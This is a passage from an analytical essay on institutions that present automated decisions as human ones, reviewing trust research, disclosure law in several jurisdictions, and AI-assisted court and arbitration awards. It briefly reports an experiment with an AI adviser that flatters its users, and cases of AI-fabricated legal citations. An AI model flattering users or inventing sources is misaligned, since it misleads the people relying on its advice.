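Solove and Matsumi even find some value in human inconsistency, because a biased official affects fewer people than a biased program that makes every decision. If three officials out of ten ignore scans, most claimants who depend on a scan still get a fair reading, whereas all of them lose if a model that decides every claim gives scans no weight. This advantage shrinks over time if the agency finds the fault in its model, because it can then correct the fault for everyone at once, while changing the habits of three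 officials is slow.

Some of the argument is out of date, because language models can now read a surgeon's letter, and an agency no longer has to turn Ruth's life into numbers before a machine can assess it. The point about values has held up better, since the AI systems gave different answers about breaking a contract.

Solove and Matsumi are almost as doubtful about human checks, because they expect colleagues to be suspicious of an official who departs from an algorithm. This is a problem for the view that an agency can be honest simply by making the statement "someone considered your case" true, because reviewers who are given more time may still mostly approve the algorithm's decisions.

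### Responsibility without control

Ruth takes comfort in believing that someone answers for a decision, but that belief can be unfair to the official. In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) uses the term quasi-automation for cases where a person only rubber-stamps what a machine decides. He describes border police who receive the names of air passengers whom an algorithm considers suspicious. An officer may in theory ignore a name, but Wagner thinks it highly unlikely that one would, partly because the force uses each search to test the algorithm's predictions. If the algorithm picks out the wrong passenger, the officer who searched him is personally liable, and Wagner found no framework that would make the software's developers liable.

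Self-driving cars also put a human nominally in control. A driver needs about 10 seconds to take back basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, which is too slow for most emergencies. Wagner suggests that the driver is there partly to reassure the public and to be liable after a crash.

Wagner proposes seven signs of quasi-automation. Four concern the time, training, information and authority that a real review needs. The others are heavy personal liability, poor support in stressful work, and a system that makes the person adapt to the machine. Liability is the most revealing sign for Ruth's agency. If the nominal reviewer faces discipline for any wrongful refusal she signs, the agency seems to have hired her to absorb blame. He also treats a reviewer's rare disagreement with the machine as a warning, though a low override count proves little by itself.

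Wagner thinks that rules for fully automated decisions should also cover quasi-automated ones, so that employers can't escape them by adding a "human fig-leaf", his term for a person who has no time to think. On how to handle mistakes, he points to aviation, where European rules protect front-line staff who act in line with their training and experience but not those who are grossly negligent. Courts in aviation cases increasingly examine the organisation's procedures instead of looking for one guilty individual. Under this approach, the agency in Ruth's case would pay for a bad refusal and have to fix the model, which would help the next claimant more than reprimanding the woman who signed.

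### Whether people are owed a human decision

All these arguments depend on the assumption that a human decision is worth having. Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that people have no general right to one. He limits his claim to decisions that are made in large numbers and have enough past data for good predictions, such as those about welfare claims, hiring and bail. For these decisions, he thinks machines often make fewer mistakes overall than people do.

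Huq also disputes that a human decision-maker shows more respect than a machine. A claimant may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who decides quickly and may dislike her. People who already feel the stigma of claiming benefits might prefer a machine, which passes no personal judgement. A human does not necessarily explain more either, since an ordinary defendant may find a court as baffling as an algorithm. Huq suggests that the remaining case for human decision-makers may be "little more than an aesthetic preference" for dealing with people, which the next generation may not share.

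Huq's most challenging argument concerns mistakes that only a human would catch. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she lost federal housing assistance until a conscientious official looked into it. Huq agrees that her treatment was wrong but doubts that a right to human review would reduce mistakes overall. Undeserving claimants, whom he calls the Elizabeth Taylors, would appeal too. A reviewer can't easily tell the two groups apart, and wealth or education may be a better predictor of who appeals than the merits of the claim.

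Whether the extra errors outweigh the corrections depends partly on how many people with good claims appeal. Suppose 300 people appeal to an official, 100 with good claims and 200 without, and he recognises 80 of the good ones. He makes things worse overall only if he also approves more than 80 of the bad claims, or 40 percent. But if only 30 people with good claims have the energy to appeal and he recognises 24 of them, approving just 12 percent of the bad claims cancels the gain. Huq's objection is therefore weak where deserving people can easily appeal, and becomes more serious as appealing gets harder for them. An agency could keep human review and help people like Ruth to appeal.

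Huq also cites the history of federal sentencing. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that judges no longer had to follow the sentencing guidelines, which work like a simple algorithm. Sentencing differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found wider racial gaps. He sees this as a warning about adding human discretion to a formula. He acknowledges that differences alone don't prove the new sentences were worse, because that depends on what sentences are for.

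Huq tentatively proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. Under this right, the model should not depend on flawed data and should meet the usual standards of its industry, and lawyers still have to work out what due process, privacy and equality require of it. This meaning of "calibrated" is broader than the statistical one, which requires only that a model's percentages match the facts, so that about 38 of every 100 people with a score of 38 percent qualify.

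Solove and Matsumi agree with Huq more than their papers' titles suggest. They quote with approval his statement that machines are not yet suited to decisions with an ethical component, but the three disagree about how many decisions have one. Huq considers welfare claims suitable for machines, presumably because he thinks deciding them means applying fixed rules to known facts. That may be true of an income test, but deciding whether pain "substantially" limits someone's work requires a judgement about how much limitation is enough.

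Even if Huq is right, his argument does not excuse human-washing. If nobody is owed a human decision, the agency can send the plain notice and has no need to pretend that Ruth received one. She also can't use a right to a well-calibrated model if she believes an official decided her claim, because she would not think to ask about the model's data, its error rate or the missing field for her scan.

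## How people react when they learn a machine was involved

Everyone who rated a hybrid court knew that an algorithm had taken part. Ruth would know only if the agency told her or somebody else found out. Either would probably lower her trust in the agency, and how tempted the agency is to keep quiet depends on how much each would lower it.

### The cost of admitting it

*Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, published in full as *The transparency dilemma*. In every experiment, participants placed less trust in people or firms that disclosed using AI than in those that did not. The participants included students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors.

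University of Arizona's *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire* reports that students trusted a professor 16 percent less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 percent less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less. Grading is closest to Ruth's case, because a professor who marks a paper also decides an individual's result under rules. These percentages are hard to compare with those from other experiments because they depend on where the scale starts. On a scale from 1 to 7, a fall from 5 to 4.2 is 16 percent of the rating but 20 percent of the distance to the bottom of the scale.

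Schilke and Reimann also tried gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed the AI's output, but trust still fell. Ruth's agency would probably choose the wording about human review if it wanted to disclose its software while losing as little trust as possible.

The researchers attribute the penalty for disclosing a machine's involvement to a loss of legitimacy, which they mean more loosely than the right to decide. People expect human effort in writing and thinking, so a machine's work seems less proper to them. According to OBHDP (2025), the newsletter of the journal that published the research, the penalty goes beyond algorithm aversion and appears whether disclosure is voluntary or mandatory. A law requiring every agency to disclose would therefore not remove the penalty, though no agency would look worse than the others for being honest.

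Trust fell most when a third party revealed the AI use. Schilke and Reimann conclude that disclosing it may be better than hiding it.

Disclosing a machine's involvement does not always lower trust. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites a study of advertising in which disclosure raised trust in some cases and lowered it in others. According to *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), Akpinar and colleagues found that readers of research abstracts with no disclosure speculated about who had written them, and that a disclosure ended the suspicion and made the abstracts seem more trustworthy. Disclosure may therefore help where readers already suspect a machine, but Ruth probably does not, because her letter has an official's name on it.

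How a creator discloses the use of AI also affects people's reactions. In the crowdfunding experiment in *How to Disclose?* (2026), willingness to pledge money averaged 4.3 when a creator's statement about AI seemed authentic and 2.7 when it did not. Both figures are for disclosures, so they do not show whether an authentic one does as well as saying nothing.

### Doctors who say they use AI

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed fictional advertisements for family doctors to 1,276 American adults. The advertisements differed only in what they said about AI. Participants rated the doctors from 1 to 5.

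| What the advertisement said | Trustworthy | Would book an appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 3.88 | 3.61 |
| AI for administration | 3.66 | 3.32 |
| AI for diagnosis | 3.62 | 3.16 |
| AI for treatment | 3.61 | 3.15 |

Trust fell by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, which is fairly small. The doctor who used AI for paperwork lost almost as much trust as the one who used it to choose treatments, and the three AI versions did not differ significantly from one another.

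*Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment, run in November 2025 with 1,030 Americans. Half saw doctors who said they used AI for diagnosis and therapy, and half saw doctors who said they never did. Participants rated the doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent, and were less willing to book with them by roughly half a standard deviation. This gap is larger than in the earlier experiment, but attitudes had not necessarily hardened. The doctors in the comparison group promised never to use AI, and some of the gap may exist because participants liked that promise.

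The doctor's age, sex and race made no reliable difference to the penalty, but participants under 45 unexpectedly reacted more strongly than older ones on almost every measure. Huq suggested that the next generation may not share today's preference for dealing with humans, and Schilke and Reimann think the penalty may fade as AI spreads. The age result is weak evidence against both ideas, though the study's researchers had not planned the analysis in advance and treat it cautiously.

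In both experiments the doctors used AI to run the practice or treat patients. Neither tested a doctor who lets AI draft a letter and then signs it.

### Judges who use AI for bail and sentencing

Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, recruited 1,800 Americans, a third of them Black, a third Hispanic and a third White. Half read about a bail decision and half about a sentencing decision. The judge relied on expertise alone, on both expertise and an AI tool, or on the tool alone. In the last case, the judge was a reviewer in name only, and participants knew that the judge had relied on the tool.

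Participants picked words to describe what they had read. Fine and colleagues scored each positive word, such as "honesty", as 1 and each negative word, such as "biased", as −1. Participants also answered questions about legitimacy and procedural justice on scales from 1 to 5.

| The judge relied on | Word score | Legitimacy | Procedural justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 7.20 | 3.32 | 3.44 |
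| Expertise and AI | 5.59 | 3.24 | 3.35 |
| AI | 1.41 | 3.14 | 3.21 |

Every drop is statistically significant. Between the first judge and the last, the word score fell by about 1.2 standard deviations, but legitimacy and procedural justice fell by only about 0.4. The scales probably understate the reaction, because many of their questions were about judges in general ("Judges are fair and impartial"), and a story about one judge is unlikely to change someone's view of all judges.

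The middle row conflicts with Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues' finding that people rated a hybrid court as highly as a human one. On the two scales, the judge who used both expertise and AI scored about 0.2 standard deviations below the judge who used expertise alone. Demir and colleagues could easily have missed a difference this small, but Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues had enough participants to detect it. The results may differ because their participants judged a court, whose procedures somebody else had set up, while Fine and colleagues' participants judged a person who had chosen to use an AI tool. The penalty Schilke and Reimann found applies to the user of AI, so it would show up more in the second case. Ruth's agency could test this by telling some claimants that "the agency uses software" and others that "the official who decided your claim used software".

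Most of Fine and colleagues' figures don't support the claim in their summary that Black participants trusted decisions made with AI more, and saw them as fairer, than White and Hispanic participants did. Black participants gave higher legitimacy ratings (3.30, against 3.21 for White and 3.19 for Hispanic participants), but these are averages over all three judges, including the one who used no AI. The effect of AI did not differ significantly by race for either legitimacy or the word score. For procedural justice, the pattern by race and type of judge did differ between bail and sentencing, so there may be a racial difference in one of the two settings.

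Hispanic participants chose less favourable words than White participants (4.35 against 5.17), again averaged over all the judges. A court would be wrong to take these results as evidence that Black defendants would welcome AI, especially since Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues found that Black liberals still had doubts about the hybrid court.

Fine and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted AI in the justice system and how much they thought judges trusted it. Each extra point of trust that participants attributed to judges went with 0.38 points more trust of their own among White participants and about 0.64 points more among Black participants. Fine and colleagues infer that endorsement by judges shapes public trust, but they did not vary how much judges trusted AI, and people who trust AI may assume that judges do too.

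### What people assume when nobody tells them

Experiments since 2019 have shown that a message loses much of its effect when readers learn or suspect that AI wrote it. People trusted Airbnb hosts less if they thought AI had written the hosts' profiles. They also found an apology less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, if the writer had used AI. These experiments resemble a world in which every message carries a label, unlike most real messages.

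Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, therefore added the ordinary situation, in which people are told nothing about how a message was written. They asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex, which was a friend's thank-you note, a nanny application, a cover letter or feedback on a project. ChatGPT had written all the emails. Zhu and Molnar told some participants that Alex had written the message alone, some that AI had generated all of it, some that it could be either, and the rest nothing. Participants then rated Alex on ten qualities, such as sincerity and diligence, which the researchers combined into a standardised score.

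| What participants knew | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| AI wrote it | −0.94 |

The gap in ratings between a known human author and a known AI author is about 1.7 standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of research. Yet people who were told nothing about authorship judged Alex as generously as people who were assured he wrote every word. Nearly half the participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks.

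Zhu and Molnar estimated how suspicious people were when the possibility came up. They assumed that an uncertain reader averages the two certain impressions, weighted by how likely each author seems:

I(uncertain) = (1 − p) × I(human) + p × I(AI),

where p is the chance the reader gives to AI. With the scores above, 0.13 = (1 − p) × 0.39 + p × (−0.94), so p is about 0.19. Even with a reminder, readers thought it about four times as likely that Alex had written the message himself.

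On this formula, a writer scores higher by staying silent than by admitting that AI wrote everything, unless the reader is already certain that it did. Suspicion also hurts honest writers. Alex's score, for example, fell by 0.26 when readers were unsure. If claimants came to suspect every official letter, a reviewer who writes her own would lose some credit because other officials had kept quiet about using AI.

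In an article for The Conversation, Molnar describes two experiments with more than 1,300 participants. Frequent users of AI were slightly more forgiving than other participants when they knew that AI had written a message, but they were no more suspicious when they had no information about how it was written.

People also say they want AI use disclosed, but they react badly when it is. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (2026), showed 547 people a work email or social media post about remote work and told them that the sender had written it alone, written it with AI's help, or left it entirely to AI. Participants thought disclosure was important, but trusted the sender less and were less willing to rely on the message when AI had been involved. Sahebi and colleagues warn that this creates "perverse incentives" to hide AI use.

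Courts face the same combination of a demand for disclosure and a reason to avoid it. Los Angeles Superior Court began a pilot in March 2026 in which software summarises filings and drafts tentative rulings for civil judges. Kolmogorov Law's *New survey finds 73% of Californians unaware courts use AI* (2026), a press release, reports the litigation firm's online poll of 400 adults. In the poll, 91 percent said courts should have to tell the parties when AI helped prepare a ruling, and 64 percent said they would be uncomfortable if AI helped prepare one in a lawsuit involving their business. The poll is small and the firm was seeking publicity, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

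### The chance of exposure at which silence stops paying

Suppose Ruth's agency measures claimants' trust on a 100-point scale, using invented numbers for illustration. If it tells claimants about the software, trust is certain to fall by 10 points. If it says nothing, trust stays the same if nobody finds out and falls by 25 points if a journalist does.

Let p be the chance of exposure. Silence then costs 25p points on average, which is less than 10 whenever p is below 0.4. In general, silence stops paying at

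p* = (loss from disclosure) / (loss from exposure).

Schilke and Reimann found that exposure does more harm than disclosure. Disclosure is therefore the better choice only if the chance of exposure is above a threshold, p*, which is below 1. If exposure does twice as much harm as disclosure, silence is better until the chance of exposure reaches 50 percent. If it does five times as much harm, the threshold is 20 percent.

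Silence is even more tempting because exposure may take years. Suppose the chance of exposure is 5 percent a year and trust does not recover once it has fallen. The chance that someone has found out by year ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent, and in that year the average loss of trust is the same for silence as for honesty. But silence does better in each of the first nine years, so its total loss does not exceed that of honesty until about year 21. A director who plans to leave after four years has only a 19 percent chance of still being there when the agency is exposed.

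The calculation includes only the agency's losses, not what Ruth loses if a misleading letter discourages her from appealing. An agency that passed the publicity test would not need to make this calculation.

### Who gets found out

The chance of exposure depends heavily on who is reading. In the two federal cases from 2025, opposing lawyers noticed the errors within weeks. The consequences for one of the judges, Judge Wingate, continued into this autumn. On October 22, a federal appeals court vacated the preliminary injunction he had granted the plaintiffs against a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges, and reassigned the case (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*).

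An institution therefore risks least by not mentioning the machine when the people affected have no lawyer to check its decisions, as at Ruth's agency, and when the software makes no obvious mistakes.

Lawmakers can change the calculation by making exposure more damaging. The Queens Daily Eagle (2026), in *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors*, describes a bill in New York's legislature that would set disciplinary consequences for judges who use AI recklessly in their decisions. In the invented example, doubling the loss from exposure to 50 points would halve the break-even chance to 20 percent. But a judge who discloses her AI use makes it easier for someone to file a complaint against her. If the threat of discipline also doubled the loss from disclosure, the break-even chance would return to 40 percent.

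The alternative is to make exposure more likely. Schilke and Reimann suggest that mandatory disclosure could work if organisations enforced it strictly with tools such as AI detectors. Zhu and Molnar doubt such tools because nobody can reliably tell whether AI wrote a text, particularly when a person has edited it. An auditor could tell more easily from the agency's contracts and software logs than from Ruth's letter alone.

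### Whether the lost trust was deserved

People may be right to trust something less when they learn a machine was involved, although calling the fall in trust a "penalty" suggests they are wrong. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of how people react when social media posts credit AI, found that viewers often accepted a disclosure without trusting the image more. It concludes that lower trust "may be an appropriate consequence of disclosure" rather than a sign that the disclosure failed.

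This reply is strong in Ruth's case, because she should trust a signed letter less if the signer hardly looked at her file. Zhu and Molnar similarly argue that readers treat the effort of writing a message as evidence of what the writer thinks and feels. A friend who sends unedited AI thanks therefore gives less evidence of gratitude than one who writes the same words. The new information gives people a reason to revise their opinion, as does the reminder that AI can copy managers' biases.

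But if the fall were a sensible response to information, it should be larger when the machine did more. In Fine and colleagues' experiment, it was far larger for a judge who relied entirely on AI than for one who used it alongside expertise. In the doctors' advertisements, it hardly depended on how much the machine did, and Schilke and Reimann found a loss of trust even when AI had only proofread. An agency that uses software to check spelling could then suffer much like one that lets software decide, which would give the first little reason to disclose its use and the second little reason to improve.

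Trust can also fall for both good and bad reasons at once. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 15 of every 100 valid claims, and the software wrongly refuses 8. When Ruth learns that software decided her claim, she is right to stop believing that a person weighed her evidence, but wrong if she concludes that a mistake is more likely than if an official had decided. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* calls trust calibrated when it matches what AI can reliably do. Telling Ruth only that software was involved gives her no error rates, so it doesn't help her calibrate her trust in the software's accuracy.

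How people act after a disclosure matters more to Ruth than how they rate the agency. In the 2026 doctors' experiment, participants were more likely to want a second opinion if their doctor used AI. Prajod and Cools (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, had 40 people read news stories with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure lowered trust, but readers checked sources more often when they knew AI was involved. Ruth's claimants can appeal instead of getting a second opinion, so a disclosure that lowers trust could still help those wrongly refused by prompting them to appeal.

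Lower trust does not always change behaviour, though. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people received advice from an AI that tended to flatter its users, with either no label or one of three labels. A label saying only that the adviser was an AI had no measurable effect, presumably because people already knew. Explicit warnings about flattery lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but had little effect on how far people followed the advice. Similarly, a claimant might think less of the agency after reading about its software but still not appeal.

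## What courts, agencies and arbitrators should disclose

A disclosure is useful to Ruth if it helps her decide whether to appeal. Learning that software "was involved" doesn't help, because that could mean it checked the spelling or made the whole decision. Most of the rules in force in December 2026 depend on whether a machine took part or whether a human took part enough, and few require anyone to tell her what the human did.

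### The European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. It must provide safeguards in each case. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person reach a human, put their case and contest the result. The conditions are tighter for health data, which Ruth's file is full of. The organisation must also tell people that it makes decisions by automated means and give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

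These duties apply only to decisions that are "solely" automated, but an agency can't avoid them just by adding a human signature. Under 2018 guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, human oversight has to be more than a "token gesture". The overseer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and has to consider all the relevant data. Ruth's nominal reviewer has the authority, but she can't consider the data in forty seconds. The refusal she signs is therefore probably an automated decision in law, and the agency would then owe Ruth the same information as if it had sent the plain notice.

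The Court of Justice of the European Union extended the restriction in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone credit after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, since the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA hadn't refused the credit. The ruling could also cover an official who reads Ruth's file but nearly always follows the 38 percent.

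In February 2025 the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The judges held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over the formula would not. If the company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court must see the material and weigh the company's interests against the customer's. The court's suggestion closely resembles the German letters that made automated decisions seem fairer by telling people what would have changed the result.

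The AI Act's duties apply whether or not a decision is solely automated. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems that deal directly with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. If an automated voice rang Ruth, its provider would have to make sure she knew it was automated. A caseworker who read out the machine's refusal would have nothing to disclose under this rule, because he is human.

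The duty that would help Ruth most applies to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess entitlement to benefits and those that help judges or arbitrators apply the law to a case. An organisation that uses such a system to make, or help make, decisions about people must tell those people that it does. But the EU amended the Act in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the amendment postponed the high-risk obligations for these uses from August 2026 to December 2027.

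Article 86 also lets a person seriously affected by such a decision demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made it. It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a delay to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so going by the wording, it has applied since August. But the article that defines high-risk systems is in the delayed part, so an agency could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* advises organisations to check the date of each obligation separately rather than assume a general postponement.

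### The United Kingdom

The UK has replaced Article 22 with rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Parliament set no minimum time for human review and no list of tasks the reviewer must perform. Organisations may make most automated decisions without consent or a special law, as long as they tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Decisions that use health data still face tighter conditions, so Ruth's agency would gain little from the change.

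Central government departments must also publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public. Journalists can use these records, but Ruth would have to know they exist and work out which tool had handled her claim.

The judiciary of England and Wales asks for much less. Its guidance on AI, updated in October 2025, makes judges personally responsible for whatever they issue in their own name and tells them to check AI output for accuracy. Judges do not generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, so a judge who asks an AI to summarise the papers and then writes her own ruling need not disclose that she used it.

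### The United States

The Wisconsin Supreme Court heard Eric Loomis's appeal in 2016 and let his sentence stand. Judges may consult a COMPAS score, it ruled, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any report that includes a score must also carry written warnings:

- The company treats its method as a trade secret, so nobody can disclose how it weighs the factors.
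- The score describes groups of offenders, not the individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population.

These warnings describe the tool in general and are the same for every defendant, so they don't explain what raised his own score or how the judge interpreted it. Requiring judges to give independent reasons may even make the score's influence harder to see, because a judge swayed by it can usually find something else in the file that supports the same sentence. The Court of Justice's approach to trade secrets would have helped Loomis more, because a court would have examined the method on his behalf.

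The federal judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025 warns against delegating decisions to AI. It encourages judges and their staff to consider whether to disclose that they used AI, but does not require disclosure.

A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a similar standard for judges in that state. Judges who use generative AI in deciding cases should protect confidential information, check what the software produces, and consider whether to disclose its use in anything they give the public. For other court work, a separate rule requires disclosure only if the final version of a public document consists entirely of AI output, so a clerk who rewrites one sentence of an AI draft does not have to disclose that AI was used.

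California's *SB 574* (GovBuddy, 2026), which the governor signed on September 30, requires lawyers to disclose their use of generative AI to the court for every document they submit, but judges need only consider disclosing their own use. The law also requires the state's Judicial Council to publicly revisit the standard for judges. Like most California laws signed this year, it should take effect on January 1, 2027. In contrast, the Illinois Supreme Court's policy, in force since January 2025, is that lawyers should not have to disclose AI use in their pleadings.

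### Brazil and Colombia

A resolution that Brazil's National Council of Justice adopted in March 2025 lets judges decide whether to mention in a decision that they used generative AI to help write it. But the court's internal system must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. The parties may never learn of it, though an auditor can count how often each judge uses the software. Of the rules described here, this one does the most to help an outsider find out afterwards whether a judge used AI.

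Colombia requires judges to disclose their use of AI. In 2023 a judge in Cartagena asked ChatGPT whether an autistic child should be exempt from fees for therapy, and included its answers in his ruling. The Constitutional Court reviewed the case in 2024 and found that he had not let the software replace his own judgement. It held that judges who use AI must state clearly what they used it for, how far they relied on it, and where the results appear in the ruling. The judiciary's governing council then issued guidelines in December 2024.

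The Cartagena judge's disclosure would have met that standard, which did not yet exist. It also made the legal review possible, and it brought him worldwide publicity that he would have avoided by keeping quiet.

### An AI arbitrator with a human signature

Arbitration is private, and the parties can agree to almost any procedure. The American Arbitration Association opened its AI Arbitrator in November 2025. It handles two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. Mayer Brown (2025) describes it as the first tool a major arbitral institution has used to generate awards, which are binding decisions, and reports that developers trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards.

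The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes how a case proceeds:

1. Both parties agree to use the service. If either refuses, they get an ordinary arbitration.
2. Each party submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The software summarises them, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
3. The software produces a timeline and summaries of the case, the claims and the main issues. The parties comment on these for the human arbitrator.
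4. The software summarises the key issues again for the arbitrator, who can edit the summaries, and then analyses each one. The arbitrator can give it feedback.
5. The software drafts a proposed award. The arbitrator reviews it, revises it as needed, and issues it.

The parties can correct the software's early summaries of their case, but they never see its analysis of the key issues or its draft award. They therefore can't correct its reasoning about who should win, which is where an arbitrator is most likely to follow it too readily. Ordinary arbitrators don't show anyone their notes either. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) suggests the process may be more transparent than a typical arbitration by the same association, which is right for the early summaries.

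The association advertises the service as "100% Human Judgment", and explains underneath that a human arbitrator issues the awards. The explanation is accurate, but the slogan is accurate only if judgement means the final approval, because software picks out the issues, analyses them and proposes a result before the arbitrator decides. Some human-washing is worse, since nobody can join this service without knowing that an AI takes part. But the parties don't learn how much the arbitrator changed, because the award would look the same whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or only corrected a date.

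Quinn Emanuel quotes a video in which the American Arbitration Association admits that "no one is going to trust an AI arbitrator" that answers at the press of a button. So the human is there partly to win acceptance and partly because an award made without one might not be enforceable. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the law professor Amy Schmitz doubts that American courts would enforce a purely automated award under the 1925 federal arbitration law. KJK's *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator* (2026) describes the enforceability of the new service's awards as largely untested.

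The savings are also hard to verify. The association's page cites "early results" in which cases finish 20 to 25 percent faster and cost at least 35 percent less, but it doesn't give the number of cases. Bloomberg Government reported in February that the service would cut a case from 60 to 75 days to 30 to 45, a reduction of 40 to 50 percent. As of March 2026, neither estimate could have come from finished cases, because Quinn Emanuel reports that the AI Arbitrator had not yet issued an award.

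No reliable public report of an award has appeared since, but arbitration is confidential, so there may be unreported awards. In September the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced an AI programme for its arbitrators and mediators, and Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion* reported that the association's chief executive was leaving to run the judiciary business of Clio, an AI company.

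The slow start is weak evidence about whether people would accept the decisions. Construction contracts signed before the launch don't mention the service, so both sides have to agree to use it after a dispute has begun, and a company that owes money has little reason to want a faster ruling.

California's new law may stop the service there. It bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. Commenting on an early version of the bill with the same wording, Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) concluded that California-based cases could not use the AI Arbitrator, and the Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* expected it to become "virtually unusable". The association can answer that its arbitrators delegate nothing, because they decide after reading the AI's draft. Its slogan, "100% Human Judgment",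 could therefore also serve as a legal defence. The law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that federal arbitration law might also override the state's ban.

The California law also imposes a narrow duty to disclose. Arbitrators must tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record, and let them comment as far as practical. An AI's analysis of the parties' own documents arguably comes from inside the record. If so, an arbitrator who is not barred from using it need not disclose it. According to Bloomberg Government, the association's own guidance goes further and requires arbitrators to disclose the tools they use.

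### Awards that losing parties blame on AI

A losing party can ask a court to annul an arbitration award on the grounds that software wrote it. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a consumer who lost an arbitration against the video game company Valve complained that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role". The award mentioned facts that nobody had put in evidence, such as horror content on the children's platform Roblox. SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* reports that the award arrived 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays, and that the petition alleged the arbitrator had spoken of using ChatGPT for writing and of wanting to finish before a trip.

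LaPaglia's lawyers also asked ChatGPT about the Roblox paragraph, and it replied that the awkward phrasing suggested an AI had written it. Valve pointed out that his lawyer in the arbitration had been sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had invented. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) reports that a federal judge dismissed the petition that December because the amount in dispute was below the $75,000 required for jurisdiction. She did not rule on the AI question. ChatGPT's opinion about who wrote a paragraph is almost worthless as evidence, and human arbitrators also get facts wrong. The speed and the alleged remarks were better evidence, but they don't show what the arbitrator did with the tool.

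A Canadian challenge to an arbitrator's decision succeeded in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). A care provider had claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health body for beds it had kept available. The arbitrator dismissed the claim in August 2025 because the provider had missed a 90-day deadline. To show that such deadlines are valid, he cited an article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award, none of which existed. The reference numbers of the three decisions led to unrelated cases, and the nearest match for the arbitration award concerned a deadline in a statute, not a contract.

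Santé Québec argued that the court couldn't conclude without an expert that AI had been used. Justice Martin Sheehan replied that civil cases require proof only on a balance of probabilities. Since every legal source the arbitrator relied on was fictitious, Sheehan inferred that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up reviewing the result. Sheehan annulled the award on April 22, 2026 and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes this as apparently the first time a state court has set aside an award drafted by AI.

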